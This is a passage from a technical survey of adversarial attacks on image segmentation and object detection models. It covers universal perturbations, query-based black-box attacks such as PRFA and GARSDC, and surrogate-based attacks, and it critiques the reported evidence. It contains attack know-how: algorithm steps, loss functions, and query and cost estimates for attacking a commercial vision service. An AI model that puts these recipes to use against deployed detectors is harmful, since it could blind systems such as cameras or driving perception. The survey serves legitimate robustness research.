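Here y′ₖ is the attacker's target label map for image k, and L averages the classification loss over pixels. The attack took 60 steps with λ = 1. A change that moves one pixel toward its target label may move another away from its own, so the loss ignores any pixel that already has its target label with a confidence above 0.75. The gradient then comes only from the other pixels.

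In the first version of the attack, Metzen and colleagues used the correct label map of one street scene in Mönchengladbach as the target for every image. They used 2,975 other street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset to compute a pattern intended to make FCN-8s, an early segmentation model, return that map for any input. On 500 new photographs, the model gave 60.9% of pixels the target label at ε = 2, 91.0% at ε = 10 and 96.3% at ε = 20. An attacker could use such a pattern on a fixed surveillance camera to make the model keep returning the label map of an empty room.

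The published results lack the baseline needed to interpret these percentages. Street scenes share much the same layout, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so a fair share of pixels would match the target map without any attack. This affects the figure for ε = 2 most. The example images, though, show the chosen scene replacing quite different ones.

The pattern looks like the target map, with buildings and fences appearing as mostly horizontal and vertical edges. When Metzen and colleagues gave the model the pattern alone, its output closely resembled that map. This agrees with the later account of dominant labels, in which the network responds mainly to the perturbation.

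The second version removes one class and leaves the rest alone. The target map is the model's own prediction with every pedestrian pixel relabelled to match the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. Because pedestrians take up few pixels, an unweighted loss mostly favours preserving the background, and the resulting pattern hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels while preserving 96% of the background. Metzen and colleagues therefore weighted pedestrian pixels at 0.9999 and the rest at 0.0001, which hid 92% and preserved 86%. They also built the pattern from repeated square tiles, which leaves fewer values to fit. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrians on new images but damaged more of the background. The altered maps looked patchy enough that a person checking them would probably become suspicious.

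Both patterns worked without changes on another street dataset, CamVid. With the fixed-map pattern, the output matched the chosen map on 78% of pixels. The other pattern hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and kept 79.6% of the background. As with perturbations made for single images, the attacker could damage another model's output but could not control it. The fixed-map pattern lowered PSPNet's mIoU from 75.8 to 8.8, but the overlap between PSPNet's output and the chosen map was only 9.5 on the same scale.

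### Emptying a detector's output

A fixed pattern cannot depend on the number or location of objects in an image, so it cannot give each proposal its own wrong label, as Dense Adversary Generation does. The natural goal for attacking a detector is therefore one that is the same for every image, such as making all objects vanish. In later attacks on promptable segmentation models, the prompt varies as well.

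In a two-stage detector, the proposal network is the obvious target for a universal perturbation because it picks out the boxes that contain an object of any kind. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (2018) had already attacked this network with a loss that disturbs the labels and shapes of the proposed boxes. The paper calls its attack universal because many detectors and instance segmentation models share this component, but the attack computes a new perturbation for each image.

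*G-UAP* (Wu, Huang and Gao, 2019) uses a single perturbation for all images. The perturbation causes the proposal network to classify foreground as background, so the second stage receives no good boxes to label. The attacker does not have to assign labels to proposals or count the objects. Wu, Huang and Gao report that the attack worked on three detectors and two datasets and that the perturbations transferred. The attack needs a proposal network, so it does not apply to one-stage detectors.

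*Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection* (Li, Zhang and Huang, 2021) defines the attack's goal by the detector's final output. Its algorithm, U-DOS, searches for one perturbation that suppresses all the objects in an image. Like G-UAP, U-DOS is a vanishing attack, and neither lets the attacker choose a false label such as "traffic light".

### Patterns from classifiers, and patterns from nowhere

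Computing a pattern on a detector requires access to the detector's weights. In *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) computed theirs on image classifiers instead. They trained a generator to turn random noise into a pattern, which they scaled to fit ε = 20 and added to photographs. They adjusted the generator until the classifier gave each photograph the label it had considered least likely before the pattern was added.

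The patterns were smaller than the images in the detection datasets, so the researchers either stretched each pattern to fit or tiled it and cropped the excess. With a ResNet generator, tiling did more damage than stretching in all 36 comparisons, probably because stretching changes the scale of the fine texture. The best pattern, from the classifier DenseNet-169, lowered YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 40.9 to 10.0 when tiled, and Faster R-CNN's on Pascal VOC from 69.5 to 24.1. Stretching the same pattern lowered them only to 19.1 and 40.1. In the example images, the detectors mostly missed objects.

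Those results come from the best of many settings, chosen by their effect on the test images. Other patterns from the same type of generator lowered YOLOv3's mAP by as little as 12.1 points. More training data did not help. The tiled DenseNet-169 pattern lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 30.9 points when trained on the first 50 ImageNet classes, but by 19.1 when trained on all 1,000.

A second set of results used a different generator, a recursive U-Net. The damage to each detector was identical to the first decimal for all six training-set sizes, and nearly identical for all three classifiers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the generator's recursive structure. But if training made no difference, the damage can hardly have come from anything the generator learned about the classifiers. Perhaps any strong, regular texture at ε = 20 would have done as much damage. The experiments include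 no control that could settle this, such as random noise or a shuffled pattern, although Xie and colleagues had run one in 2017.

The work of Zhang, Benz and colleagues makes the suspicion more plausible. They computed universal perturbations without any real photographs. GD-UAP, an earlier method that also needs no photographs, searches for a pattern that increases the activity in every layer of a network, which is almost the reverse of dispersion reduction. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), it also worked against segmentation and depth estimation. Zhang, Benz and colleagues instead trained on artificial "jigsaw" images, patchworks that are locally smooth, like photographs, but vary in how fine their pieces are. They minimised the cosine similarity between the network's scores for an image with and without the perturbation, which pushes the two sets of scores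 apart and needs no labels.

On five classifiers, the jigsaw patterns changed 84.1% of labels on average, compared with 51.6% for GD-UAP in its basic form and 82.5% for the 2016 algorithm, which uses real photographs. Using real photographs with the same loss raised the average to 94.2%.

They tested the jigsaw patterns only on classifiers. For detection and segmentation, they used a much simpler, fixed repeating pattern that they did not train. They had tried horizontal lines, vertical lines and checkerboards.

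| Victim | Score | Clean | With the untrained pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | mAP | 37.0 | 18.3 |
| Mask R-CNN | mAP | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| FCN, ResNet-101 | mIoU | 63.7 | 26.9 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | mIoU | 67.4 | 20.3 |

This pattern used no surrogate, data or queries, yet it halved the detectors' mAP. Zhang, Benz and colleagues do not state ε for these tests, but in their main classifier tests it was a tenth of the full range, or about 25, which is plainly visible. At that strength, a checkerboard cut the average accuracy of eight classifiers to 25.3%, while unstructured noise left it at 67.3%, so the pattern's regularity matters as well as its strength. A universal attack on detectors at ε = 20 therefore has to do more damage than a checkerboard before anyone can credit the damage to what it learned from a surrogate.

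### Building a pattern from labels alone

All the methods described above that learn a pattern need the weights of some network. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built a pattern by querying a classifier that returns only its top label. Their attack, DUAttack, starts with an empty pattern and a set of 500 images.

At each step, the attack picks a random diagonal line of pixels, which wraps around at the edge of the image. It forms two candidate patterns, one that adds a small amount to those pixels in one colour channel and one that subtracts it, and scales both back to the permitted size. It then adds each candidate to the sample images, sends the results to the classifier and counts how many labels change. The candidate that changes more labels becomes the new pattern. Each step also uses a running record of earlier choices so that later changes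 don't simply cancel earlier ones.

Each change follows a diagonal, so the finished pattern has diagonal stripes. Wu, Zhou and colleagues chose this design because the first layers of convolutional networks respond strongly to stripes. The striped version fooled a handwritten-digit classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure for 83.1% of images, compared with 44.9% for a version that picked pixels at random.

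They then described the attack as universal across images, models and tasks. The evidence that it is universal across tasks is thin. They computed a pattern on a VGG-16 classifier and added it to 64 random Pascal VOC test images. YOLOv3 "detected incorrectly" on 35 of them, or 55%. With so few images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 67% from sampling error alone.

The larger problem is that it is unclear how much of the 55% the perturbation caused. YOLOv3 makes mistakes on clean photographs too, and Wu, Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the 64 it got wrong before the attack. They also do not define an incorrect detection. If one missed chair in a crowded room counts, the clean error rate could be high. They give no mAP and no comparison with random noise or plain stripes. For the face detector DSFD, they chose photographs with faces and show some failures, such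 as a missed baby's face and a face detected on a table, but do not say how many photographs they tried. The tests show that the pattern can change a detector's output on some images, but a checkerboard can do this too.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues do not report or compare query counts, since the finished pattern needs no queries. But building the pattern can take a million queries, with 500 images, 1,000 steps and two candidates per step.

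### What the attacker gives up

A universal perturbation has to work on unrelated images, so it usually does less damage than a perturbation of the same size made for a single image. The clearest figures come from ImageNet classifier tests by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, who computed perturbations on VGG-16 and also tried them on ResNet-50. The sizes below convert their overall measure into a typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value, assuming the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels.

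| Attack | Made for | Typical change | Fooled, VGG-16 | Fooled, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | One image | 2.9 | 94.8% | 55.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | One image | 2.6 | 96.1% | 39.7% |
| 2016 universal algorithm | All images | 10.1 | 57.8% | 28.3% |
| DUAttack | All images | 10.1 | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| DUAttack | All images | 2.9 | Not given | 8.0% |

At a typical change of 2.9, a single gradient step fooled ResNet-50 seven times as often as DUAttack did, partly because DUAttack used only labels. The 2016 algorithm used VGG-16's gradients, but even with changes more than three times as large, it fooled both networks less often than the perturbations made for single images. It used only 500 sample images here, and does better with 10,000.

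In segmentation, too, universal perturbations are weaker than those made for each image at equal ε. Metzen and colleagues' universal perturbation hid 92% of pedestrian pixels and left 86% of the background predictions unchanged, while per-image perturbations did both almost perfectly. The regionally homogeneous perturbation of 2019 is an exception because it beat single-image attacks, but those attacks had to transfer from a surrogate model to the detector, and overfitting to the surrogate can weaken them.

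Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, tried to recover some of the lost strength by training one pattern against two tasks. They used a network that estimates distances from a single photograph and a PSPNet that segments street scenes, and combined their gradients:

g = w₁ · ∇L₁ / ‖∇L₁‖ + w₂ · ∇L₂ / ‖∇L₂‖

The double bars stand for the sum of a gradient's absolute values. Dividing each gradient by this sum puts both on the same scale, so only the weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each task contributes. The resulting pattern increased the errors in estimated distance more than a pattern trained on the depth network alone did. It is an early example of a perturbation that is both image-agnostic and joint.

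A fixed pattern may have another drawback, because a defender who obtains it can train on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were the first to try this, with little success. They retrained VGG-F on images carrying ten of their universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. It still changed 76.2% of labels, compared with 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, a new perturbation changed 80.0%.

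For an attacker who pays for queries, the choice between one perturbation for every image and a separate attack on each depends on the number of images. If DUAttack uses a million queries to find one pattern, an attack that needs 1,000 queries per image is cheaper for fewer than 1,000 images. An attack that needs five queries per image is cheaper for fewer than 200,000, and it can also adapt its perturbation to each image.

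## 2021 to 2022: attacking detectors through queries alone

By 2019, attacks that use queries to build a new perturbation for each image needed few queries to fool classifiers. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) fooled three ImageNet classifiers with averages of 197, 73 and 31 queries per image, and failed on at most 0.3% of images. When other researchers adapted the method to detectors, with the same perturbation limit ε, it used more than 3,000 queries per image and still left the detectors with roughly half their accuracy.

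### Why detectors take more queries

Square Attack is a random search that starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each randomly set to +ε or −ε in every colour channel. At each later step, it picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε in each channel, and queries the model with the changed image. It keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. In these tests, ε was 0.05 of the full colour range, or about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255.

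The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer processes the image in small square windows. For a given number of changed pixels, a square fills the most windows completely. On a ResNet-50 classifier, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

This search depends on a score that moves a little with every useful change. In *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave two reasons why detectors are harder to attack. The first is non-maximum suppression, which removes overlapping boxes that score lower. Suppose three overlapping "car" boxes score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90, so the detector reports only the first. If a perturbation cuts the first score to 0.60, the detector reports the second box instead, still a car at 0.93, perhaps a few pixels away. The attacker sees a drop of 0.02 and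 can't tell that the first box lost 0.35, or that the third would replace the second.

Xie and colleagues got around a similar problem in 2017 by attacking thousands of proposals at once, but a black-box attacker can't list the proposals.

The second reason is that detectors score many boxes. A classifier attack has to change one decision, while a detector attack has to change the decisions for every box that could report any of the objects. Two corner pixels define a box, so an image with d pixels has on the order of d² possible boxes, but this count overstates the difficulty because detectors don't score them all. Faster R-CNN scores only about 21,600 reference boxes in a 600 by 1,000 image, which contains about 90 billion possible boxes. The number of reference boxes also grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, not its square.

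### The Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack

Liang, Wu and colleagues described their attack, PRFA, as the first query-based black-box attack on object detectors. It adapts Square Attack by searching only near objects, reversing the sign of the perturbation in half of each square, and at first testing several squares with one query.

The restricted search area comes from an observation about white-box attacks, whose strongest changes cluster around the outlines and key points of objects. An attacker could locate these areas with another model, such as one that segments objects, but the reported experiments used only the victim's own output. The attack works as follows:

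1. Use the victim's predicted boxes to mark the area to search.
2. Pick random squares in that area. Each one initially covers 5% of the image's area.
3. Fill each square with a perturbation of size ε, then reverse its sign in one half, split either vertically or horizontally.
4. Send the image and compute a loss from the returned boxes. Keep the change if the loss improves.
5. Repeat for up to 4,000 queries, using smaller squares as the attack goes on.

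In an image of 500 by 400 pixels, the first squares measure 100 by 100. By query 2,000, the attack has halved their area five times, to about 18 by 18.

The sign reversal is meant to break up the original box by making the detector treat two halves of an object as different things. The idea came from seeing what worked in experiments, and the mathematical argument for it relies on several approximations.

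The loss adds up one term for each pair of a predicted box b and a real object g of the same class:

- IoU(b, g), if the box's score s is at least 0.9
- λ · (s − s′), if s is below 0.9, where s′ is the highest score of any other class and λ sets the balance between the two kinds of term

The attack tries to move confident boxes off their objects and to lower the scores of less confident boxes. Besides scores, it can use the positions of the boxes, which classifiers don't provide. The attacker doesn't know the objects' true boxes but could use the boxes the detector predicts on the clean image instead.

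The rival score s′ is a bigger problem because the loss, as written, needs the score of a second class, while Liang, Wu and colleagues assume that the detector returns only boxes and one top score for each. They place this setting between score-based and decision-based attacks. Against a service that returns one label and one score per box, the attacker would have to drop or replace the part of the loss that uses s′. Attacks that use no scores followed from 2024.

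They tested the attack on 100 COCO images and compared it with Square Attack using the same kind of loss. The table gives mAP as a fraction, so 0.54 is 54 on the scale used in earlier sections. The average number of queries is in brackets.

| Victim | Clean | Square Attack | PRFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.28 (3,786) | 0.21 (3,331) |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.23 (3,505) | 0.20 (3,500) |
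| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.25 (3,192) | 0.24 (2,949) |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.21 (3,578) | 0.23 (3,395) |

PRFA clearly beat Square Attack only on Faster R-CNN, not on the one-stage detectors ATSS and FCOS. It did slightly less damage than Square Attack on FCOS, though gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 may not mean much with 100 images. PRFA and Square Attack both did far better than methods that estimate gradients. NES, one of these methods, used all 4,000 queries on Faster R-CNN and lowered its mAP only to 0.49. Suya and colleagues found the same pattern for classifiers.

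These mAP figures average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so they fall even when boxes only become less precise. At a threshold of 0.5, PRFA lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.72 on clean images to 0.42, and YOLOv3's from 0.70 to 0.46, so both detectors still found many of the objects.

Liang, Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of each of the three changes on Faster R-CNN. Restricting the search area lowered the remaining mAP from 0.28 to 0.26. Adding the sign reversal lowered it to 0.24 and saved another 325 queries. Adding parallel squares instead lowered it to 0.22 but saved only 154 queries. All three together lowered it to 0.21.

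The parallel squares have a surprisingly large effect. In theory, testing P squares per query should improve the rate of convergence after Q queries from 1/√Q to 1/√(QP). But each query returns one result for all its squares, and the attacker must keep or discard them together, so three harmful squares can cancel a helpful one. The attack also starts with four squares per query and drops to two after 20 queries and one after 100, so more than 95% of the queries in a typical run test a single square. Either the first 100 queries matter a great deal, or part of the measured gain is due to chance.

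PRFA's perturbations also transferred to other detectors. Perturbations found by querying Faster R-CNN lowered accuracy to 0.30 on ATSS, 0.27 on FCOS and 0.22 on YOLOv3. Three attacks that used Faster R-CNN's gradients, including dispersion reduction, brought Faster R-CNN's own accuracy close to zero but left ATSS at 0.39 or higher.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the search. Perturbations found by querying FCOS left YOLOv3 at 0.16, while those found by querying YOLOv3 left it at 0.24. If the victim's feedback caused most of the damage, the second figure should be lower. High-contrast squares may harm most detectors wherever they are placed, much as an untrained repeating pattern halved the mAP of two detectors in tests by Zhang, Benz and colleagues. In the original Square Attack, the initial stripes alone fooled a VGG-16 classifier on at least half of the images. A useful control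 would add random squares of the same sizes without feedback, but the published comparisons don't include one.

### GARSDC: adding false objects

In *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2022) presented GARSDC, an attack designed to remove correct detections and create false ones at the same time. They expected the false boxes to keep new correct boxes from replacing the removed ones.

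False boxes also lower mAP directly. Suppose a class has one real object in the test set, and the detector finds it with a score of 0.8. The average precision for that class is 1. If the attack adds a false box of the same class with a score of 0.9, the correct box drops to second in the ranking, where precision is one half, and the average precision falls to 0.5. The detector still finds the object, so a low mAP after GARSDC doesn't mean that the detector is missing objects. This matters if the concern is, say, a car failing to detect a pedestrian.

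For each box of class c, the attack computes a margin m, the highest score of any other class minus the score of c. Like PRFA's loss, this needs more than one score per box. The attack then minimises

−½ · Σ m (correct boxes) + ½ · Σ m (false boxes)

which pushes correct boxes towards a wrong label and protects the labels of false ones. Liang, Li and colleagues describe this as a search for Pareto-optimal solutions, meaning perturbations that no other perturbation matches on both goals and beats on at least one. But with both weights fixed at ½, the two goals become a single number, and the attack looks for one compromise between them.

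The search uses a genetic algorithm to improve a population of two candidate perturbations. The algorithm replaces parts of the one that scores worse with parts of the better one (crossover), then changes it at random (mutation).

A perturbation has over two million values, too many for the genetic algorithm to handle at once. GARSDC therefore works on one random patch at a time, which is the "random subset selection" in its name. The patch starts at 5% of the image's size and shrinks on much the same schedule as in PRFA. To judge a patch, GARSDC weights each box's margin by the box's overlap with the patch, so that distant boxes don't affect the result. It discards patches unconnected to any box. It then divides each remaining patch into four parts, runs the genetic algorithm in each, and combines the results, which is the "divide and conquer" step.

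Liang, Li and colleagues give a bound on how far the result can fall short of the best possible one. The bound assumes that changing more of the selected values never makes the attack worse, which is not guaranteed for a detector.

### Starting from surrogate gradients

GARSDC takes its two starting perturbations from surrogate models, so it doesn't rely on queries alone. To choose the surrogates, Liang, Li and colleagues reviewed the backbones of more than 40 detectors. Over 80% used ResNet or a close relative such as ResNeXt. The rest used more heavily modified versions of ResNet, as in DetectoRS, or their own designs, as in YOLOX. In transfer tests on nine detectors, perturbations worked well on detectors of the same type as the surrogate, and perturbations from ResNet-based surrogates also worked on most of the others. The 80% figure describes detectors published by 2022, which may differ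 from those that companies deploy.

The surrogate models are Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and SSD with a VGG-16 backbone. Only ResNet-50 has residual blocks, so the perturbations computed on the two models should differ enough to be worth mixing. The attacker computes each perturbation with 20 gradient steps, because with more steps it began to overfit to its surrogate. Gu and colleagues had found the same for segmentation.

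The paper names eight victim detectors, but its main results omit two of them, Cascade R-CNN and FreeAnchor. The query limit was again 4,000, and ε was about 13.

| Victim | Clean | PRFA | GARSDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.20 (3,500) | 0.04 (1,837) |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.23 (3,395) | 0.15 (3,106) |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.31 (3,570) | 0.16 (1,838) |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 (3,697) | 0.12 (2,817) |
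| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.31 (3,220) | 0.23 (2,691) |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.41 (3,925) | 0.28 (2,938) |

GARSDC left lower scores on all six and used about 1,000 fewer queries per image on average, a 29% reduction. The abstract misstates this as cutting queries "by about 1000 times".

The PRFA figures for ATSS and FCOS are identical to those published in 2021, so they are probably the same measurements. However, the 2021 paper lists a ResNet-50 backbone for FCOS, while the GARSDC paper lists a ResNeXt-101. If GARSDC attacked a different version, the FCOS row compares results on two different models.

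Liang, Li and colleagues write that the gains came mainly on small and medium-sized objects, which is true in relative terms. In absolute terms, GARSDC's average lead over PRFA was largest for large objects, at 15 points of mAP, compared with 13 for medium ones and 9 for small ones. The researchers also show some altered segmentation outputs but give no scores for them.

The next table shows what each part of the attack contributes on two of the detectors.

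| Version | GFL | YOLOX |
|---|---|---|
| PRFA | 0.31 (3,571) | 0.31 (3,220) |
| PRFA, also rewarding false boxes | 0.27 (3,604) | 0.28 (3,109) |
| PRFA, starting from one surrogate | 0.21 (3,359) | 0.31 (3,175) |
| Genetic algorithm on the whole image, one surrogate | 0.25 (3,401) | 0.42 (3,600) |
| The same, with random patches | 0.20 (3,133) | 0.29 (3,201) |
| The same, with divide and conquer | 0.18 (3,037) | 0.31 (3,170) |
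| Full GARSDC, two surrogates | 0.16 (1,838) | 0.23 (2,691) |

The genetic algorithm on its own did worse than PRFA with the same starting point, and dividing the patches slightly hurt the attack on YOLOX. The second surrogate reduced the query count the most, accounting for 1,199 of the 1,733 queries saved on GFL and 479 of the 529 saved on YOLOX. So most of the saving came from information about other models that the attacker had before sending any queries.

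### What these budgets mean for a real service

On ATSS, PRFA needed about 3,500 queries per image to lower mAP from 0.54 to 0.20, and GARSDC needed 1,837 to lower it to 0.04. Liang, Li and colleagues suggest that GARSDC did unusually well on ATSS because its ResNet-based starting perturbation transferred well to that detector. One year later, Cai and colleagues reported an mAP of 0.00 on ATSS after ten queries, using five surrogates.

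The averages also depend on the 4,000-query limit. NES averaged exactly 4,000 queries on three of the four detectors, which suggests that unfinished attacks were counted as 4,000 queries. If so, PRFA's average of 3,500 could mean that a quarter of the images took 2,000 queries and the rest used the whole budget, while GARSDC must have finished early on more than half of the images to average 1,837. Neither average shows how many queries the unfinished attacks would have needed. The averages also cannot be compared directly with Square Attack's figures for classifiers, which count only successful attacks, although almost all of those attacks succeeded.

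Both papers tested open-source detectors, but commercial prices give an idea of what the attacks might cost. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, object detection is free for the first 1,000 images each month and then costs $2.25 per 1,000, up to five million. Beyond the free allowance, attacking one image would cost about $7.90 with PRFA (3,500 queries) and $4.10 with GARSDC (1,837 queries). Attacking 100 images in one month would cost about $785 and $411, respectively. That is affordable for an attacker with a few chosen images, but it adds up over thousands.

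Time may be a bigger obstacle. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the attacker can't send all the queries for an image at once. At one query per second, PRFA would take 58 minutes per image and GARSDC 31, both too slow to keep up with a live camera. If a service allowed 1,000 queries a day, an image would take four days with PRFA and two with GARSDC.

The queries are also conspicuous because a run sends thousands of copies of one photograph, each usually differing from the last accepted version only in a small patch. A service that compares new images with recent ones has many chances to notice this. Spreading the queries over several accounts would not help if the service compares images across accounts. The perturbations may attract attention too, since Cai and colleagues describe them as clearly visible. Both attacks are also untargeted, despite the thousands of queries.

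## 2022: surrogate models steered by a handful of queries

GARSDC needed fewer queries mostly because of its surrogate models, but it still used thousands of them to adjust pixels. Between December 2021 and August 2022, a group at the University of California, Riverside, published three attacks that compute perturbations entirely on surrogate models. The attacker uses queries, if any, only to choose among a few of these perturbations. Zikui Cai is the first author on all three papers and on the 2023 paper cited in earlier sections.

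### Changing the other objects too

Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, started from the idea that a detector's label for one object depends partly on the other objects in the image. Chairs often stand near tables, so a detector may be more likely to mislabel an object as a table if it also detects a chair. Their attack therefore changes other objects in the image, called helper objects, to suit the false label intended for the main one, the victim object.

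The attacker first counts how often each pair of classes appears together in a large set of photographs. Dividing the counts for class t by their total gives p(c | t), the chance that an object seen alongside a t belongs to class c. The attacker also records how far apart the classes usually are and how large they usually look. In the paper's example, the goal is to make the detector label a bird as a table. Because p(chair | table) is 0.46, the attack also tries to get a second bird labeled as a chair. If the image has no objects left to change, the attack tries to make the detector report a chair where there is none, at an average distance and of average size.

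An attack plan is a list of the labels the attacker wants. The first plan changes only the victim object, and each later plan adds one helper, whose label the attacker draws from p(c | t). The draws are independent, so the helpers may not suit one another.

For each plan, the attacker computes a perturbation that lowers a weighted sum of the losses of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, then sends the perturbed image to the victim model. If the victim outputs the false label in the right place, the attack stops. Otherwise the attacker tries the next plan. Five helpers allow at most six queries, which would cost about 1.4 cents at the Google prices quoted earlier, compared with $7.90 for PRFA. The attacker uses the victim's output only to decide when to stop, so boxes and labels are enough.

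Cai and colleagues tested it on 500 images each from Pascal VOC and COCO. Each image had two to six objects, and the target label was one that did not appear in the image. As a control, they ran the attack with random labels and positions for the helpers. The table gives the average success rate on six victim models: RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor, DETR and Deformable DETR.

| Dataset | ε | Victim object only | Random helpers | Helpers chosen by context |
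|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 10 | 17.6% | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 20 | 28.9% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 30 | 34.5% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| COCO | 10 | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| COCO | 20 | 18.6% | 27.9% | 30.4% |
| COCO | 30 | 21.8% | 31.4% | 34.9% |

Choosing helper objects by context raised the success rate by 7 to 17 points over attacking the victim object alone, but randomly chosen helpers produced between half and four fifths of that gain. Part of the reason may be that an attack on the victim object alone has one plan, and so one attempt, while attacks with helpers have up to six. A fairer baseline would attack the victim object six times from different random starting points.

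The gains also appear on the surrogates, where the attack doesn't need to transfer. On Pascal VOC at ε = 10, the success rate on Faster R-CNN rose from 40.0% with no helpers to 52.4% with random ones and 55.8% with context. This also suggests that retries, or some general benefit of disturbing the whole scene, matter more than the detector's reliance on which objects usually appear together. Context does help, since it beat random helpers on average in all six settings.

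The attacker can build the co-occurrence tables without the victim's training photographs. The tables from Pascal VOC and COCO had an average correlation of 0.90 across the classes the two datasets share. Adding helpers beyond the fourth or fifth brought little further gain.

### One attempt against a suspicious detector

Defenders can also use context, by raising an alarm when the detector's list of objects contains a combination that never occurs in ordinary photographs. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) assumes a victim with such a check and an attacker who cannot query it beforehand and can send only one image.

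The check passes a list of objects only if every pair of labels on it has appeared together somewhere in the training photographs. Suppose an image shows a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign, and the attacker wants the model to label the crosswalk as a boat. Boats and stop signs never appear together in the training photographs, so the system raises an alarm. If the attacker also gets the model to label the stop sign as water, the list becomes person, boat and water, which passes.

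Many lists would pass, and with only one attempt the attacker wants the one that is easiest to bring about. The attacker therefore prepares a table M in advance by running attacks on surrogates. The entry M(a, b) is the estimated probability that the attack can turn an object of class a into class b at a given ε. The attack then has four steps:

1. Choose the false label t for the victim object.
2. List the labels that appear together with t more often than some threshold.
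3. For each other object, of class a, pick the label b from that list with the highest M(a, b).
4. Compute one perturbation for the whole plan and send the image.

As written, step 3 compares each helper's label with t but not with the other helpers' labels. The victim checks every pair, so a plan could fail that check even if every relabelling worked.

Cai and colleagues computed perturbations on Faster R-CNN and tested them on RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox, using 500 Pascal VOC images. An attack succeeded only if the model gave the victim object the false label and the whole list passed the check. For comparison, they gave another attacker the co-occurrence table but not M, and let it add one helper at a time until an attempt succeeded. The results table shows averages over the three tested models.

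| Attack | Attempts | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels chosen without regard to context | 1 | 15.7% | 27.6% | 28.1% |
| Labels that fit t | 1 | 23.0% | 47.0% | 50.9% |
| Labels that fit t, chosen with M | 1 | 26.3% | 49.6% | 56.5% |
| One helper at a time | Up to 2 | 24.4% | 39.9% | 39.7% |
| One helper at a time | Up to 3 | 30.3% | 47.9% | 54.4% |
| One helper at a time | Up to 6 | 40.7% | 61.7% | 70.1% |

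Most of the gain comes from choosing labels that fit the context, as expected when the victim rejects labels that don't. The same holds for Faster R-CNN itself, where the attacker has the weights. At ε = 10, labels that fit the context succeeded on 65.2% of images, compared with 30.4% for labels chosen without regard to it. The table M, the most resource-intensive part of the method, added 3 to 6 points on the three victims.

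According to the abstract, the single attempt beats up to three rounds of the step-by-step attack. If a round means an attempt, this holds on average at ε = 20 and above, but at ε = 10 the single attempt beats only two. The result also depends on the surrogate. With perturbations computed on Libra R-CNN, the single attempt beat two step-by-step attempts only at ε = 30 and above, and never beat three on average. Even yes-or-no feedback from the victim model therefore helps a lot. With six attempts at ε = 10, the attacker who could see the outcome succeeded on 41% of images, compared with 26% for the one who could not.

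The zero-query attacker also has to know the victim's rule. The experiments gave both sides the same co-occurrence table, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge would rarely happen in practice. Preparing M also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to estimate the success rate for every ordered pair of different labels (380 for Pascal VOC's 20 classes, 6,320 for COCO's 80) and repeat this for every surrogate and every ε. Light JPEG compression (quality 95) cut the average success at ε = 10 from 26.3% to 17.4%, though it also weakened the step-by-step attack.

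### BASES: a search over weights

The context-aware attack used the same mix of surrogates for every image and victim, with four times as much weight on Faster R-CNN's loss as on YOLOv3's. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) instead searched for the mix, using the victim's scores to decide which surrogates to favour. Their attack, BASES, was designed mainly for image classifiers.

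The first part of BASES is what the paper calls a perturbation machine, which runs on the attacker's own computer. It takes an image x, a target label y′ and one weight wᵢ for each surrogate fᵢ. It then uses projected gradient descent to find the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, that minimises the weighted ensemble loss:

Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ( fᵢ(x + δ), y′ )

The result depends on the weights, so call it δ(w). The second part looks for the weights whose perturbation works best on the victim model f_v:

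minimise over w: L_v( f_v(x + δ(w)), y′ )

One optimisation sits inside the other. The inner one adjusts every pixel, has exact gradients and uses no queries. The outer one has no gradients, and each choice of weights it tries costs one query. For a classifier, the attacker can work out the victim's loss L_v from the scores it returns. The search changes one weight at a time:

1. Start with equal weights, compute the perturbation and query the victim.
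2. Raise the first weight by a fixed step, compute a new perturbation and query again.
3. Lower the first weight by the same step instead, and query again.
4. Keep whichever of the two gave the lower victim loss, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next weight. After the last weight, return to the first.

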